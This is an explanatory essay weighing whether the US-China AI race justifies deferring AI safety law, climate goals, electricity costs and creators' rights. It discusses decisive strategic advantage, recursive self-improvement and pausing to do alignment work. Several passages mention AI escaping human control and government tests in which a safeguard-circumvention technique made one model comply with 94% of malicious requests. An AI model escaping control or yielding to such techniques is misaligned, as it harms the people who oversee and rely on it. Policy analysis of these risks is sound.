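# Whether the race to build advanced AI justifies deferring other priorities

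## What does it mean to put the AI race first?

The AI race is the competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, to be first to build advanced artificial intelligence. Many American politicians, officials and technology executives argue that their country has to win and that, until it does, it should put off other aims such as safety rules for AI developers, climate goals, affordable household electricity, and protecting the rights of writers and artists whose work AI companies use. Some critics deny that the competition is a race, while others accept that it is one but dispute how far it justifies deferring those aims.

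People also speak of a race between companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A government could restrain this commercial competition at home through ordinary law, without a treaty, but a common argument against doing so is that the other state would gain. The case for leaving the companies alone therefore relies on the race between states.

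### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run them. It depends on advanced chips, data centres and electricity, so disputes about AI policy quickly come to involve land, water and power lines.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as able as the most competent humans at all or nearly all mental tasks. Definitions differ in detail. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires that level in every cognitive domain, while *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires it in most cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. The choice of definition matters to anyone who proposes to wait until the race is over. When OpenAI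 released its model GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, some of its leaders spoke of AGI's arrival, and so did Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia. Yet within days, Axios reported, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was treating the race as unfinished, ruling out any pause because China would not pause either.

Superintelligence is AI far more able than any human. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The US government now uses the term for AI in general. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. An official document that mentions Super Intelligence may therefore refer only to ordinary AI, such as the AI-powered portal to federal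 services that Trump unveiled the same day.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. Most writers follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which refers to "complete world domination". The usual route to such a lead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, so that progress accelerates and a small head start widens. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use the term "dominance doctrine" for the expectation that the first state or company with sufficiently advanced AI would gain this kind of power. They point out that the doctrine assumes the winner can control its own system. This is the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system act as its makers or users intend.

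In its strict sense, "AI race" also means a race to decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a defined end state, and that a lead in ordinary prosperity is not one, since there is no such thing as a GDP race. Much political talk about the AI race uses a looser sense, in which the United States is ahead and wants to stay there, and a country can be ahead in that sense for decades without winning.

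### How the claim took shape

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). It aimed to "build China's first-mover advantage" in AI (English translation). *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) highlighted the plan's goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

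Western researchers were already uneasy about calling AI development a race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations that year.

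Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety reporting soon after returning to office in January 2025. That July, the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", which set "global dominance" as the goal and deregulation as a main way to reach it. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), treats the idea of a race with China as central to this policy shift and quotes both Democrats and Republicans who share the idea.

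The dispute over slowing down began in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up. The heads of several rival companies agreed.

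Trump answered on 13 September that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*), and he repeated the line on social media the next day. His adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", an attempt to lock in an early lead through rules that hold back newer rivals (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). At the end of the month, six companies, including Anthropic, signed a one-page voluntary safety accord at the White House, which Amodei called only "a start". Within days, Trump had turned down proposals for joint safety work with Beijing (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

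Trump's slogan is a claim about how much is at stake. It leaves open what a regulator, a court or a county board should give up to help win the race, and people who repeat it can mean quite different things.

### Deferring, trading off, abandoning

Deferring a priority means putting off action on it for the sake of the race, with the stated or implied intention of returning to it. Trading it off means accepting less of it in exchange for more of something else, and treating that exchange as final. Abandoning it means no longer pursuing it.

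A state can trade off, defer or abandon the goal of keeping household electricity bills low. It makes a trade-off if it lets new data centres raise bills by a few dollars a month because it values the added compute more highly. It defers the goal if it postpones a promised rate cut until the race is won, in which case it still owes its residents something. It abandons the goal if it decides that high bills are no concern of government. A family could not tell from that month's bill which of these had happened.

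The three call for different defences. Defending a trade-off takes one comparison of values. Someone defending a deferral also has to say what event will end the wait and show that the priority can wait that long. The state can make up for a late rate cut with a refund, but a well that has run dry may not refill. If the event that ends the wait never comes, the deferral becomes abandonment without anyone having chosen it. Arbel and Tokson think the AI race has no finish line short of conquering or permanently disabling the other side. If they are right, deferring a priority until "after we win" sets no date for returning to it.

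American leaders have argued in all of these ways. On 13 September, as Superville and Tang reported, Trump suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks of AI. This is an argument for deferral, since it implies that safety will be easier to address after the race is won. A day later he called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", and said the same of climate change, according to Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’* (2026). If the danger does not exist, there is no reason to return to it later, so this second argument supports abandonment, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a trade-off argument when he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Evidence that AI could escape human control would refute the hoax claim but not the argument for winning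 first. Its effect on Hegseth's argument would depend on how large the risk turned out to be.

### How much precedence?

Supporters of deferral can also disagree about how much priority the race should have over other goals. The weakest version of the claim treats the race only as a tiebreaker when other reasons are evenly balanced. A stronger version gives the race more weight than its ordinary benefits alone would justify, but a large enough loss elsewhere can still outweigh it. The strongest version puts the race ahead of everything else until it is won.

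Let L be the balance of the ordinary reasons for and against a decision, positive if they favour it, and let R be how much the decision helps the country in the race, measured on the same scale. A decision passes ordinary cost-benefit analysis when L + R is greater than zero. The tie-breaking rule uses R only when L is zero. Giving the race extra weight means approving the decision when L + wR is greater than zero, for some weight w larger than one. The overriding rule means approving it whenever R is positive, whatever L is.

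Suppose a company asks a county board for a permit to build a large data centre. Residents object that the project would raise electricity bills, drain wells, and bring air pollution and noise, and that the company would also get tax breaks. Fortune (2026) found these objections across the political spectrum in August 2026. The company promises jobs and tax revenue, and adds that the country needs the compute to stay ahead of China.

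A board that uses the race as a tie-breaker first treats the application like one for any other large industrial building. If the harm to the wells clearly exceeds the local benefits, the board refuses the permit without considering China. If the company then agrees to pay for its own power lines and recycle its cooling water, the harms and benefits may be about equal. In that case, the board grants the permit because of the race.

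Extra weight leads the board to approve some projects that it would otherwise turn down, but the board still has to ask how much this particular building contributes. Say the local balance L is −10. If R is 2, the board grants the permit at any weight above five. If R is 0.01, the weight would have to exceed a thousand. The board needs to estimate the difference that its refusal would make, which depends on whether the company could build somewhere else. In a post at the end of August 2026, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards and poor’*, Trump told reluctant communities that "there are plenty of other places that want them". If he is right, a refusal means the country loses only the time and money it takes to move the project, and R is small.

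Under the overriding rule, even a small R requires the board to approve the application, regardless of the wells. The board may attach conditions only if they do not slow construction. It must decide every later application the same way until the race is declared won. But if the company would build without the tax breaks, they add nothing to the race, and the board may refuse them.

Few people explicitly defend the rule that the AI race overrides other priorities, but some statements come close. In May 2026 Bessent called the American lead "of utmost importance" but still described weighing innovation against safety to find the "highest performance calculus", as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. By September he was saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Arbel and Tokson object to this last step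 because they think American leadership in AI has real but marginal benefits, which the race framing turns into "categorical imperatives". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, describe the view they attack more mildly. They say its supporters want to avoid slowing their own country's AI, and to slow the rival's, "absent other overwhelming opposing reasons", which gives the race very heavy weight but still allows other reasons to outweigh it.

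Bessent's September remark, even taken literally, does not establish the overriding rule. Even if defeat would destroy the value of everything else the country cares about, a single data centre can at most shift the odds. If it lowers the chance of losing by one in a million, it is worth up to a millionth of everything that defeat would destroy. That may be a great deal, and may justify a few dry wells, but a large enough harm can still exceed it. To get from "losing would be the worst thing that could happen" to "nothing may slow us down", one has to treat defeat as infinitely bad or believe that each small delay causes it. The stakes alone support giving the race extra weight, but how much depends on probabilities that the slogan leaves out.

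### Whose interest?

The claim can also rest on national or worldwide grounds. The national argument is that a country should race because winning is good for that country, and the worldwide argument is that its victory would be better for everyone than its rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw this distinction and treat the national version as less demanding because it needs no premise about how the winner would treat the rest of the world.

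Most of the political statements concern the national interest. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted in September 2026 that AI needed "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge over China "would be a national security threat". The White House plan of 2025 said that whichever country had the largest AI industry would gain economic and military benefits. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have made the worldwide argument that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. People often combine the two arguments, as the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner did in 2024 when he warned that "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

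The national and worldwide grounds for putting the race first have different implications. A Chinese official could make the national argument with the countries' names exchanged and find nothing wrong with it, so it shows only that Americans have reason to want an American victory, not that such a victory is right. The worldwide argument does favour one side, but that conclusion needs evidence about how the winner would use its power, including whether it would still be a democracy with working checks by then. The worldwide argument also covers people whom the national one can leave out. If the company in the permit dispute plans to run its data centre on gas, a county that reasons from the national interest will count the damage from the emissions only where it falls on Americans. A county that claims to act for the world must also count the damage abroad, including in China.

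## What is the strongest argument for putting the race first?

Countries often fall behind in an important technology without losing their independence, so anyone who wants to put AI before other aims has to explain why it is different. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, offered an early explanation in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. Others, including a leading AI developer, have since made similar arguments, but they differ from him in what they assume and what they ask people to give up.

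### Aschenbrenner's military case

Aschenbrenner extrapolated trends in computing power, spending and algorithms, and concluded that AGI would arrive by about 2027. Because AGI would speed up AI research, he expected vastly superhuman AI roughly a year later, according to the unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*. In his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that whoever had superintelligence would command billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could advance military technology by a century in less than a decade.

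Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what a lead in superintelligence would mean. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself fast enough. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the loser, because the winner could find hidden submarines, sabotage launchers with tiny drones and shoot down the remaining missiles.

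The Gulf War supports only part of this argument. It shows how much a gap of decades in military technology matters when the better weapons are already deployed. Whether a year's lead in AI would create a gap that large depends on how fast a country can test designs, build factories and train troops, and Aschenbrenner concedes that such frictions could cause delays.

Aschenbrenner's political argument is that AI might make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them. Robots that obeyed a single leader would remove that danger, and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants societies to be able to correct their mistakes. People who dislike American policy could accept this reason for wanting China to lose the race, although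 it counts equally against an American government that used superintelligence to entrench itself.

He also argued that China could catch up, because its factories could already make adequate chips and its spies could steal American algorithms or finished models. In a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American power projects were held up by environmental review and permitting. Only this gap in power construction bears directly on deferring other priorities at home. The remedy for theft, for example, is better security at AI companies, which places no burden on people who live near data centres.

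Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. That financial interest is a reason to check his premises carefully, but it does not make them false.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the economy and the balance of military power by 2028. Its paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two versions of that year. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls on chips, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. When an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the interval to set rules for AI and strengthen their cyber defences, and their lead gives them leverage in negotiations with Beijing.

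In the other version, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster in its army and economy, and it sells cheap systems to much of the world. Its government can automate repression that once needed many human enforcers.

Compute makes the difference between the two. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. A developer with more compute can run more experiments to find better algorithms and put more AI systems to work on research, so an advantage in chips compounds. Anthropic says Chinese developers have kept up through smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator,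 also called compute the most important input at a hearing described in AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. He predicted that whoever had the best models and infrastructure would probably win the 21st century.

Anthropic's argument rests on weaker assumptions than Aschenbrenner's. The company rejects the idea of a finish line and describes a continuing contest in which the leader shapes the rules. On this view, losing is a matter of degree and can be very bad even if nobody ever dominates the world. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips it wants to restrict.

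The paper recommends stricter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports. None of these requires Americans to accept higher electricity bills or wait for a safety law. A reader could support all three and still insist that data centres pay for their own power lines.

### Losing the lead for good

The columnist Marc Thiessen and the defence strategist Chris Brose argued in September 2026 that a country that loses its lead in self-improving AI cannot recover it. *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, similarly warns that every American delay helps China and that "falling behind may mean never catching up". If this is right, an ordinary policy mistake becomes far more serious. A government that overregulates car factories can relax the rules after five years, but relaxing AI rules that late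 might not restore a lost lead.

Self-improvement matters so much to this argument because it could turn the same lead in time into a much larger lead in capability. Suppose that AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year. A rival six months behind then has systems about 71% as capable as the leader's. If AI takes over AI research and capability doubles every month, the same six-month gap leaves the rival's systems only one sixty-fourth as capable.

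Acceleration has made a six-month delay much more damaging, but the rival will still reach the leader's current position six months later. The loss is permanent only if the leader uses those six months to hold the rival back, such as by disabling its data centres or gaining a military hold over it. The claim that a lost lead is lost for good therefore depends on the claim that a lead brings power over others.

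Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, offer a way to avoid this dependence. Replying to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, they distinguish definite races, which have a finish line and a permanent winner, from indefinite ones, in which each side can always catch up. They put AI among the indefinite races, along with the British and German competition to build battleships before the First World War. Even so, they think a brief Chinese lead would be dangerous. If Xi Jinping believed that China had drawn level with the United States but would soon fall behind again, he might attack Taiwan while he could, and the war could not be undone once China's lead ended.

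This version is easier to defend because it needs neither superintelligence nor world domination, but it also supports a weaker conclusion. The danger it describes comes from how Chinese leaders judge their chances in a war, and Washington can influence that judgement in other ways, such as arming Taiwan. Prasad and Welch themselves make an exception if fears about AI's safety become overwhelming.

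### Four assumptions behind racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the case for it from four assumptions:

1. It is technically feasible to build AGI, or something about as powerful, soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

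The case for putting the race first rests on four premises, and it weakens if any of them fails. If AGI is fifty years away, there is little reason to give anything up for it now. If AGI brings no decisive advantage, the loser may catch up, and other countries can at least jointly resist the winner. If it does not matter who wins, a country can let others make the sacrifices needed to build AGI, and if nobody else is racing, it can take its time.

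The assumption about feasibility looks stronger than it did in 2024. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. It is much less certain that this would turn a small lead into a decisive one. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains the reasoning, including the idea that an AI might need only weeks or hours to become superintelligent, but remains sceptical after comparing it with China's record in technology.

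In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" China's leaders woke up to AGI, and urged Americans to plan for that. He did not claim that China was already racing, so his case rests on a forecast of Chinese behaviour, which American behaviour could affect. Advocates conclude that if all four assumptions hold, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs behind that conclusion.

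### Reasons to want speed

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider arguments that do not depend on the rival. One is that the benefits of AI would come sooner. In an essay that calls for slowing down, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay means deaths that an earlier cure would have prevented. This is a serious reason to move fast, but not to beat China, because a patient in Ohio gains just as much from a drug that an AI in Shanghai designed.

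The other argument is that slowing AI would also slow the alignment research needed to make it safe, if researchers can learn to control powerful AI only by working with it. Findings about weak models may not carry over to strong ones. Strong models can also do some of the alignment research themselves, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have included this in their plans.

Amodei agrees that researchers need capable models to learn about dangerous AI. He thinks this was a good reason to hurry for a few years but is now a reason to take more time. A slowdown in 2023 would have been pointless, in his view, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 can teach researchers a great deal, so he now thinks that taking an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

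Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Researchers could make up for the lost time only if later models were much more useful to study, or if companies put many more people and computers on the problem, though a race gives companies an incentive to do the opposite.

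### A lead that buys caution

The most appealing argument for racing comes from people who are worried about AI. Aschenbrenner expects that developers may need to stop for perhaps six months at a critical point, or move much of their computing power to alignment work. A country with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead, which he describes as "cashing in" part of the lead, but if the lead were only two months, any pause would let the rival overtake it. He dismisses a treaty as an alternative because he thinks a country could break out of it too easily when the reward was a decisive advantage.

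Amodei made the same argument in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be ahead. He also said people who opposed AI legislation because China would jump ahead were "absolutely correct". He did not want to give up on regulation and hoped a wide enough lead would allow for it, though he admitted the plan might be futile.

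There is some evidence that AI development would be less cautious if China were close or ahead. Anthropic reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites tests in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting round models' safeguards. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse by customers and are weak evidence about whether either country could control a superintelligence, but they give some support to the view that which country leads matters for safety.

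The size of the lead matters too. At the hearing that AEI described, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, another think tank, put China about seven months behind. A six-month pause would use up nearly all of that lead. The United States would first need to extend it to have a comfortable margin, and whether the plan made sense would depend partly on how it did so.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back, and that the more it accelerates, the less time it has to be careful. He preferred export controls for that reason. This tradeoff complicates the case for deferring safety rules. If a company skips three months of testing, gains three months on China, and then spends them on testing, it ends up where it would have been anyway, except that it ran untested models in the meantime. It benefits only if the later testing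 is worth more, for example because the company has better tools by then. A lead that comes from better chips or faster construction of power plants doesn't require skipping tests.

Whoever holds the lead must also be willing to give some of it up by pausing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI's capabilities stay within the range it knows how to handle. When tests show that capabilities are about to leave that range, the developer has to be able to stop. A country that has told itself for years that every delay helps the enemy may find this hard. It would also have to believe that its lead was large enough to allow a pause, when both sides had good reason to hide how advanced their AI was.

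### From racing to deferral

Even if all this is right and the United States should race, that alone does not justify deferring a rule on copyright, a limit on emissions or a law on testing AI models. An argument for deferring any of them requires four more premises.

The argument first assumes that the other priority slows AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has argued against rules on the use of copyrighted material because they would harm America's chances against China, but a company can be expected to say this about most rules that cost it money. The gap between the countries also matters, not just the speed of American AI. If Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic maintains, then a rule that delays those models will delay some Chinese ones too, and the American lead will shrink by less than the length of the delay.

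The race also has to outweigh the other priority in the specific case, as it did for only some of the county board's permits.

The country must also be able to catch up later on what it puts off, or the loss must be counted as permanent in the comparison. Public deliberation is especially hard to catch up on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that passing laws and adjusting institutions take time, and that society cannot speed them up at will. A legislature that puts off AI safety for three years cannot fit three years of hearings, trials and corrections into the month when it finds it needs a law.

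Finally, the people who decide need the authority to impose the burden on those who will bear it. An elected government has some such authority, though its limits are disputed. An AI company has none over the people who live near its data centres. Yet companies have done much to promote the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

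The same problem arises for executives who want to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to pace the competition. A company's interest is a good reason not to let it both estimate how much a rule would slow it down and decide whether the rule should wait, though that interest does not show that its estimates are wrong.

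### Putting the premises together

A rough sum shows how most of these premises fit together. It is a simplification for the purpose of illustration, and none of the advocates uses it. Deferral pays if

The strongest argument for putting the race first is that doing so would prevent more expected harm than it would cause. The expected harm prevented is the fall in the chance of losing the race multiplied by the harm of losing. The expected harm caused is the rise in the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the harm of catastrophe, plus any harm from deferring other priorities that is not later repaired.

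The catastrophe here is one that AI itself causes, for example by escaping human control. The unrecovered cost is the damage from waiting that nobody can repair later. If the priority does not slow AI, deferring it cannot reduce the chance of losing the race, so the left side is zero.

Suppose a government is considering postponing for two years a law that would require outside testing of the most capable models. The numbers here are invented. The government estimates the harm of losing the race at 1,000 units and the harm of a catastrophe at 5,000. It expects the postponement to cut the chance of losing from 30% to 29%, which is worth 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 units. It estimates the irreversible damage from the postponement, such as fraud that untested models made possible, at 2 units.

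Some of its officials think the tests would catch very little. They estimate that postponing the law would raise the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, an expected loss of 0.001 × 5,000, or 5 units. Adding the unrecovered damage brings the total to 7, which is less than 10, so they favour deferral. Their colleagues have more faith in the tests and estimate an increase of half a percentage point. That makes the expected loss 25 units, or 27 with the unrecovered damage, so they want the law now.

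The two groups reach different answers only because they disagree about how much the chance of catastrophe would rise. They agree about China, how bad it would be to lose the race, and how bad a catastrophe would be. The answer changes when the increase in risk passes 0.16 percentage points, and nobody can measure the effect of a testing law that precisely.

An advocate such as Aschenbrenner could object that both groups have the sign wrong. If the country will use its lead to be more careful, or if its rival would be more reckless in the lead, a better chance of winning could make catastrophe less likely. Suppose the postponement lowered the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point overall. The right side of the sum would then be −5 + 2, or −3, and deferral would be worthwhile even if losing the race did no harm in itself. The claim that a lead allows more caution therefore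 greatly strengthens the case for racing. For the same reason, it matters whether the lead came from export controls or from skipping the tests.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives another reason not to treat this term as fixed. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train and test their systems and on whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, so AI development is not a roll of the dice with set odds. The same postponement could therefore be anywhere from fairly safe to very dangerous, depending on whether companies test their models voluntarily.

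The harm of losing matters just as much. If it were 100 units instead of 1,000, because a country that came second could recover, postponing the law would gain only 1 unit, and even the officials who doubt the tests would keep it. For priorities that have little to do with AI safety, such as authors' pay, the catastrophe term is close to zero. If losing did 1,000 units of harm and deferring such a priority had an unrecovered cost of 2 units, deferral would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of losing by more than 0.2 percentage points. Anyone who thinks deferral would also bring medical benefits sooner can subtract them from the cost.

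Some critics argue that a government shouldn't decide by such a calculation when the probabilities are guesses and one of the outcomes is a catastrophe. The calculation also leaves out who has the authority to impose costs. Even with accurate numbers, a company could lack the right to make a town pay the unrecovered cost.

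## Would coming second be a lasting disaster?

How much a country should give up to win the race depends on what would happen if it lost. It might get new drugs and software a few months late, or it might have to obey the winner from then on. Only the second outcome could justify putting nearly everything else aside. For that to happen, the winner's lead would have to be large enough to give it power over the loser and last long enough for the winner to use that power.

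### Races with and without a finish line

Prasad and Welch count AI among the races without a finish line, in which a country that falls behind, or even suffers a terrible defeat, can recover. They point out that Germany suffered a crushing defeat in one war and still attempted conquest again later.

Most important technologies have not been races with a clear winner. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. Nuclear weapons came closer to a real race because a country either had them or did not, but America's enemies soon had them too. Even when a technology has a sharp threshold, the first country to cross it gains only a temporary advantage if others can cross it later.

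Arbel and Tokson first object that the race has no end point. The White House compares AI with the space race, which one country could win by landing on the Moon first. Weapons, by contrast, have usually spread to every country with the means to build them, and Arbel and Tokson expect AI to spread faster. They think a country could win for good only by conquering or permanently disabling its rival, so they want officials who seek such a victory to say so openly and let the public debate it.

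### How a lead leaks away

Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI knowledge is so hard to contain that a country that speeds up tends to speed up its rival too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released openly, and Meta then reportedly assigned engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of covertly distilling its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

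A rival can learn a lot just from finding out that an idea works. OpenAI revealed little about the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, when it released the model in September 2024. But the release showed that a model could do much better if it used more computing power to reason before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which could do the same. Better security would not have hidden o1's improvement from China unless OpenAI had kept the model to itself.

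Spies could also steal a finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale. A company at the top level can keep out the best-resourced state attackers. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. A thief would still need enough chips and skill to run the stolen model and improve it.

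Arbel and Tokson name two exceptions. Leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on advanced chips, have lasted for decades. These leads depend on industrial capacity, enormous investment and manufacturing skills that engineers learn through practice. AI advances, by contrast, spread through papers, paid access to models and researchers who change jobs.

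The lithography example complicates Arbel and Tokson's argument, because frontier AI runs on chips made with this process. If compute decides who leads, part of the American lead is lasting. Arbel and Tokson answer that o1 shifted the competition to algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate. But reasoning models like o1 also need a great deal of compute, which is very unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

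The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, Washington can partly stop the extraction. A follower can stay close behind the leader by copying, but it cannot take the lead that way.

In business, a first mover can keep its lead through network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. Few people would join a new telephone network that couldn't reach their friends on the old one. Arbel and Tokson see few such effects in AI, since customers can switch to whichever model is cheaper or better that month, though they concede strong arguments on both sides. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), warns, however, that cheap, openly available Chinese models are winning users around the world, which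 could let China set technical standards for years even if American models stay slightly better. The United States would then lose money and influence, but it would be far from subjugated.

### How far behind is China?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models to estimate each model's capability and each task's difficulty, assuming that a model is more likely to solve a task the further its capability exceeds the task's difficulty. It then drew a trend line through the best models of each country and measured how many months separated the lines.

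On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its own list in advance and included non-public tests, which are harder for developers to train for. As a US agency, CAISI might like to find an American lead, but Epoch AI got a similar result with a similar method. Its Epoch Capabilities Index shows that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, and that every model at the frontier in that time has been American.

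In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), reflects the reaction. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, found that the size of the gap depended on the index. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the testing company Artificial Analysis' index, which gives heavy weight to short coding problems and work by AI agents. On a preliminary score for the broader Epoch index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

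These figures measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. Someone who fears defeat should care more about how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the best American model of the time, in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated that the fastest-improving Chinese developers would take nearly nine months from then to match it. The trend for China as a whole gave 11 months. These forecasts have wide margins of error and leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

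The gap in months can differ from what the gap in index points would suggest, because progress comes in jumps. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, and by 8 index points. Epoch AI says the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

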